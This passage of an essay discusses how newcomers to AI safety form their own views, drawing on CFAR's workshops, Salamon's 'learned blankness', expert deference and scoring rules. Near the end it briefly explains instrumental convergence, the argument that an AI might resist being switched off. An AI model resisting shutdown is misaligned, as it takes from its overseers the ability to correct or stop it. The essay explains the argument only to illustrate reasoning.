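CFAR stopped running its regular workshops in 2020 and largely went quiet for about five years. Salamon announced their return in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), where she describes having something of an existential crisis in 2020. She worried that too much of her work at CFAR, and in recruiting for an AI safety institute, had gone into getting many people to "sync up" on the same account of things, as a political party does. She thinks fear and urgency made this worse. She had earlier written what she called low-quality thoughts on why CFAR didn't get farther, and she isn't satisfied with them. In the discussion of the announcement, she called the curriculum "fairly cool" but said it had never improved itself to the point of giving people superpowers. She also listed new friendships and businesses, and alumni who had learned to notice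 and change habits that weren't working for them.

Salamon doesn't connect any of this with learned blankness, but her worry is relevant to it. A person who arrives treating a subject as beyond their understanding and leaves with CFAR's account of it has gained opinions but may not have done any of the reasoning.

A commenter on the announcement made a similar criticism from experience, saying that CFAR had helped many people, the commenter included, but had also fairly often damaged their thinking because it didn't treat newcomers as authors of the group's story. Sabien, who had worked at CFAR for three years, went further and advised people against attending. He didn't trust some of the staff to look after participants, who are vulnerable when they reconsider their lives among instructors of higher status. Salamon answered that she felt a duty of care then and still does, and that the mistake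 she had tried to correct was in how the community was set up.

The new workshops last four and a half days and have about 25 participants and five instructors. They still include resolve cycles and the comfort zone class. Newer material covers pride in craftsmanship and "surprise logs", in which people record when their own actions or reactions surprise them. Salamon also offers to help participants find the basic moves in their own thinking and turn them into something others can practise, even where these don't match CFAR's. The last item on her list of new topics is left open for a participant's idea.

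She also writes that CFAR's workshops don't have enough practical tests of whether a new way of thinking works, and she asked readers for suggestions. Her example of such a test comes from the Burning Man festival, where people experiment with their identities but also have to repair complicated electronics in the desert without spare parts. One participant's report, *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* (2026), describes an exercise that might help a little, in which partners take fifteen-minute turns simply watching each other try to do something.

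## Newcomers and technical questions about AI

Salamon was already working on risks from AI when she wrote *Learned Blankness*, but the essay doesn't discuss AI. Its closest example is Fred, who has an intuition about how serious nanotechnology's risks are. He can act on the intuition or ignore it, but it doesn't occur to him to examine it by asking what caused it or checking how often similar intuitions have been right.

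In a footnote, Salamon suggests that Fred could look for the causes by imagining a different situation and noticing whether his intuition changes. To test whether he has any idea of how nanotechnology would do harm, he might ask how much doom he would expect if a government developed it in something like the Manhattan Project. He might also ask whether his view would shift if John, who taught him all this, changed his mind about the chance of doom. That would test how much of Fred's opinion is really John's.

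### Testing a borrowed number

The same method works on opinions about AI. Suppose a newcomer called Maya says there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, a number she heard from a researcher she admires. She starts by asking what her estimate would be if engineers could read an AI system's goals directly from its internals, or if progress took fifty years instead of five. If she answers 20% every time, she has probably memorised the number without any model behind it.

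Next she imagines that the researcher announces a new estimate of 2%, and she finds that she would drop to 5%. If her belief is a weighted average of his estimate *E* and her own impression *M*,

belief = *w* × *E* + (1 − *w*) × *M*,

then the weight *w* that she gives him is the change in her belief divided by the change in his. Here that is 15/18, or about 0.83. This may be sensible, since he has presumably thought about AI for much longer. But it means that Maya's 20% is mostly his 20%, and anyone who hears the number from both of them shouldn't count it twice.

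The test has some weaknesses. Maya's answer should depend on why the researcher changed his mind, because a surprising experiment ought to move her even if she has a good model of her own. She may also know his talks well enough to answer every question the way he would, so she should include scenarios he has never discussed.

Fred's other question, how often similar intuitions have been right, is harder to answer for AI because nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes. Maya can check the researcher's shorter-term predictions, but skill at predicting next year's models may not carry over to predicting disasters.

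### Spreading skills without spreading opinions

CFAR's first short workshops in 2012 included a class or two on AI safety. By Salamon's account, these classes dropped out of the official programme, though AI risk still influenced her choices about whom to admit, and from about 2015 CFAR ran some specialised AI safety programmes. CFAR made its AI safety aim public in December 2016. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) wrote that work on AI safety was limited more by how well people reason together than by how many people endorse it. CFAR would therefore teach general thinking skills to people working on AI risk rather than try to spread its own current opinions.

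Her reason was that making a safe AI is a research problem, and "Nobody, today, has copyable opinions that will get us there." If so, a newcomer who learns to repeat the best existing view is much like her maths students, who could drill the laws of exponents but couldn't extend them.

She called the approach "Brier boosting", after a measure of how accurate someone's predictions are. The Brier score for a single prediction is

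(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. As a commenter, Jonah Sinick, pointed out, a lower score is better, so boosting it is the wrong way round. He also had a more serious objection. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and someone who gave it one in a million scores almost exactly 1, although the second person was far more wrong. A logarithmic score, −ln *p*, separates them properly, at 4.6 and 13.8. This matters for AI, where some people think a catastrophe is merely unlikely and others think it is close to impossible. Of course, no scoring rule can settle that particular disagreement before it is too late to be useful.

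Nine days later, in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, Salamon wrote that CFAR would try to give newcomers all the information they would want from their own point of view, including information CFAR thought misleading. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers whatever those thinkers believed, and let their arguments develop whichever side they ended up on. It would also avoid methods that would be less effective if the student knew how they worked.

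Not all readers were reassured. A commenter on *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* feared even stronger pressure to accept the community's consensus that AI safety is important, when people ought to think it through for themselves. Under the follow-up, a donor who planned to stop giving argued similarly that staff who believe AI risk matters most, and who work and socialise with people who agree, will be tempted to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that support this belief. The donor added that a layperson can check the planet's temperature but has no such way to check progress on AI risk. Another reader thought the new focus was worth it, because people can plan together more easily when they know everyone in the group is committed to the same thing.

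I think the donor has the stronger argument. Salamon's promises address deliberate manipulation, and the rule about using methods that still work after being explained is good. But the donor was worried about a bias that honest staff might not notice, and promises do little about that. Salamon's later worry that she had got people to "sync up" on one account suggests the risk was real.

### What Salamon learned from newcomers

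Salamon returned to the subject in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), after about twelve years of talking to people who were coming to take AI risk seriously. She distinguishes two kinds of problem that people tinker with. You learn more about the world by working on a reality-revealing puzzle, as a child learns how wood behaves by whittling a stick. When you work on a reality-masking puzzle, you learn to hide something from yourself.

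Salamon's example of masking comes from tutoring maths. After some months, she realised she had been unintentionally learning to get students to act as though her words made sense. She found it rewarding when they stopped showing confusion, even if they were still confused. Someone who explains AI risk to newcomers could easily fall into the same habit, since a newcomer who nods and repeats the conclusion looks a lot like one who has understood.

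She also describes what she used to see when she raised the long-term future of AI with people, even rather good scientists. Often they produced a stuck intuition, such as that AIs wouldn't harm us because they are our offspring, and moved on to lunch. CFAR had two techniques for this. "Inner simulator" asks you what you actually expect to see happen, as opposed to what you would say you believe. Salamon stresses that people have beliefs of this sort about AI even where they have no credentials that would authorise them. "Double crux" takes an opaque intuition about AI and questions it with thought experiments until you can put more of your reasons into words. (Two people who disagree can then compare theirs.)

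This is very nearly the footnote's advice to Fred, applied to AI. Salamon had the same problem in mind, but neither the 2016 announcement nor the 2020 essay uses the phrase "learned blankness", so she doesn't present her work on AI as an application of the 2011 idea.

Two reader comments from 2022 loosely connect *Learned Blankness* to AI by linking to it under posts on the subject. One is under *We're already in AI takeoff*. The other, by Lizka, is under *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), in which Katja Grace complains that people she talks to have a "can't do attitude" to slowing AI down and seem to want to dismiss the idea. Lizka agreed, and mentioned learned helplessness as a narrower case of this attitude. But Grace was writing about policy, which she contrasts with technical work, where she thinks people have been much more willing to try. She argues that if Eliezer Yudkowsky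 had taken the same attitude in 2005, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up.

### When the walls come down

The 2020 essay also describes a danger that the 2011 essay leaves out. Salamon had watched people lose common sense when they started to take AI risk seriously. Some no longer knew whether they could rest, enjoy the beach or buy a hot cocoa. Others wondered whether honesty still mattered when the stakes were so high. Some lost their sense of when to trust their own judgement and felt they should assume that a random person at an AI safety organisation knew more than they did about their own career.

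Salamon compares this to losing a childhood religion. A believer's reasons for getting out of bed and caring about friends may be tied to God, so a new atheist has to find other reasons for things that were worth doing all along. Zvi, a commenter, thought gaining a religion was the better comparison, because someone who has just found an enormously important cause will feel that cocoa is a waste of money. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, traced his own disruption to existing feelings of guilt and worthlessness, and suspected that people with such feelings are especially drawn to these ideas. If so, the people Salamon talked to may have been unusually vulnerable, and newcomers in general may be in less danger than her experience suggests.

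Salamon's own explanation is partly that teachers switch off what she calls the epistemic immune system, the habits that protect people from nonsense and rash decisions. These include dismissing absurd claims, saying "I don't know" when they lack good evidence, and keeping strange ideas separate from the rest of life. The same habits also get in the way of thinking about AI. A teacher who helps someone past them may help them reach a true belief, but leaves them less protected against the next false one.

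A commenter called Jiro defended the immune system more strongly. Jiro argued that a rule to disable it whenever it blocks accurate beliefs would mean disabling it all the time, because everyone thinks their own beliefs are accurate. Jiro compared this to requiring the police to get a warrant only when the suspect is innocent.

Another commenter, rosehadshar, gave an example from experience. Her partner had argued her into a corner about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. She thought she had to accept conclusions she disliked or admit defeat, so she admitted defeat and took a job she didn't like. It hadn't occurred to her that she could say she still wasn't happy with the argument, didn't know why, and wouldn't change her mind yet. A D. H. Lawrence novel finally got her out of it. (She later went back to similar work, because she found she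 did want to make the world better.)

Rosehadshar followed the argument to its conclusion, which looks like the opposite of blankness, but she also walled off her own unease because she couldn't defend it. Salamon's 2011 advice not to wall off your impressions applies to that unease as much as to any argument about AI.

### Forming a view of your own

People in AI safety often tell newcomers to form an "inside view", meaning a view built from their own model of how things work. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Neel Nanda describes being told that he needed to think for himself and not just work on problems because smarter people cared about them. The way he took this advice caused him so much anxiety and paralysing uncertainty that he almost gave up on entering the field. He did reach a view he was comfortable with, and by 2025 he led an AI safety team at Google DeepMind and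 had mentored about fifty junior researchers. Not everyone gets that far, and another newcomer's account is titled *How I failed to form views on AI safety*.

A set of slides on the subject, *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, blames a caricature in which having an inside view means understanding every step of the argument from first principles, and deferring means believing that AI safety matters because Yudkowsky says so. Nobody can understand every step that way, because just estimating when advanced AI will arrive takes some knowledge of economics, computer hardware, international relations, finance, deep learning and politics. Everyone therefore defers to somebody on something. Nanda says in *concrete advice for forming inside views on ai safety*, a shorter version of his account, that people often wildly overrate inside views.

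He also advises against shutting yourself in a room for months to think, because views form better while you are doing actual work. One researcher replied that they had formed their views in roughly that way, though with a lot of reading and talking with other junior graduate students. The same researcher said that people without an inside view can contribute to projects supervised by someone who has one, but couldn't immediately think of anyone who had done great independent safety research without one. This is only one person's recollection, but it makes sense. A student on a supervised project can rely on the supervisor's reasons for choosing it, but someone working alone has to decide which experiment to run next, and a 20% figure borrowed from someone else doesn't help them decide.

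People can also think they have their own view when they mostly don't. Ben Pace, commenting on Salamon's 2020 essay, recalled giving ten friends a half-hour slide presentation of his life plan on his twentieth birthday. About a week later he noticed that the presentation explained how to judge plans but not how to come up with any. He had taken the one plan that people around him talked about, publishing machine learning papers, and checked that it sounded all right, though it was a terrible choice for him. Yet in the same years he had trouble listening to anyone whose claims he couldn't confirm or understand for himself, including his mother on politics.

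### The case for not trusting your own reasoning

The blogger Scott Alexander defends something that looks a lot like blankness in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose account of ancient history is rejected by historians, he found him obviously right. Then he read the critics and thought the same of them, then of the replies to the critics, and so on. Other cranks were just as persuasive, though their theories contradicted one another. Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field and should stick with the mainstream view, however convincing the next argument seemed.

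Bayes' rule shows why this can be reasonable:

odds after hearing the argument = odds before × P(convinced | true) / P(convinced | false).

If a skilled writer could convince you equally well of a true claim and a false one, being convinced tells you nothing about whether the claim is true. Alexander's case fits the original helplessness experiments better than Salamon's does, since he had repeatedly tried to judge such writers' arguments and found that his efforts made no difference.

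Alexander limits this policy to carefully constructed arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He and Salamon still disagree, because she objects to treating a domain as inaccessible and he thinks he has evidence that some domains are inaccessible to him. Her best reply is that Alexander, unlike Fred, looked into these domains before deciding.

How much a newcomer to AI can work out without relying on experts depends on the question. An AI might resist being switched off, for example, because it would then be less likely to achieve almost any goal it had. Researchers call this an example of instrumental convergence, and following the argument takes no more expertise than seeing that standing water means a blocked drain. Finding out whether a particular AI system behaves this way takes experiments, and Maya will mostly have to rely on the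 people who run them. The chance of a catastrophe this century depends on many such steps and on a good deal of politics, and it is much closer to the kind of question on which Alexander would distrust himself.

### Keeping two numbers

Gregory Lewis offers a partial solution in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017). He argues that you shouldn't favour a view just because it is yours, and that on most contested questions you should move towards what the relevant experts think. But he separates how likely something seems on your own assessment from how likely you think it is after taking other people's opinions into account, and you can keep both estimates.

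Suppose Maya works through the arguments and arrives at 5%, while the experts she trusts average 20%. If she gives them a weight of 0.8, her all-things-considered estimate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5%, or 17%. She acts on the 17%, but when someone asks what she makes of the arguments, she says 5% and explains why. Salamon's advice and Lewis's are then compatible, because Maya thinks the question through herself and still gives the experts' view more weight than her own.

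The habit also helps other people. If ten newcomers each report a number they mostly took from the same researcher, an eleventh may think that eleven people agree when only one has worked out the number. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, guarded against this by asking participants to answer from their own internal model and to defer as little as possible.

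Keeping two numbers works less well when the experts are far apart. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who clustered into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. However, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like it. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them. Either way, Maya can't just defer to "the experts". If one camp says 2% and the other says 50%, neither camp's reasoning supports the average of 26%. Maya hoped to avoid evaluating the arguments, but she has to look at them to weight the camps sensibly.

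She might also allow for people's motives. A commenter on Salamon's 2020 essay suggested that people outside established institutions have an incentive to believe the field is incompetent, and that insiders have the opposite bias. That gives her some reason to doubt both groups, but she still wouldn't know how much to doubt each.

Newcomers also vary in how well they can consider a belief with detachment. Salamon writes that many people who told her AI risk was "only abstract" to them burst into tears or showed other strong emotion when she asked certain questions. Someone in that state may not be able to give their own alarm a weight of 0.2, even if the arithmetic supports it. Salamon found that talking to others who had been through the same thing helped such people.
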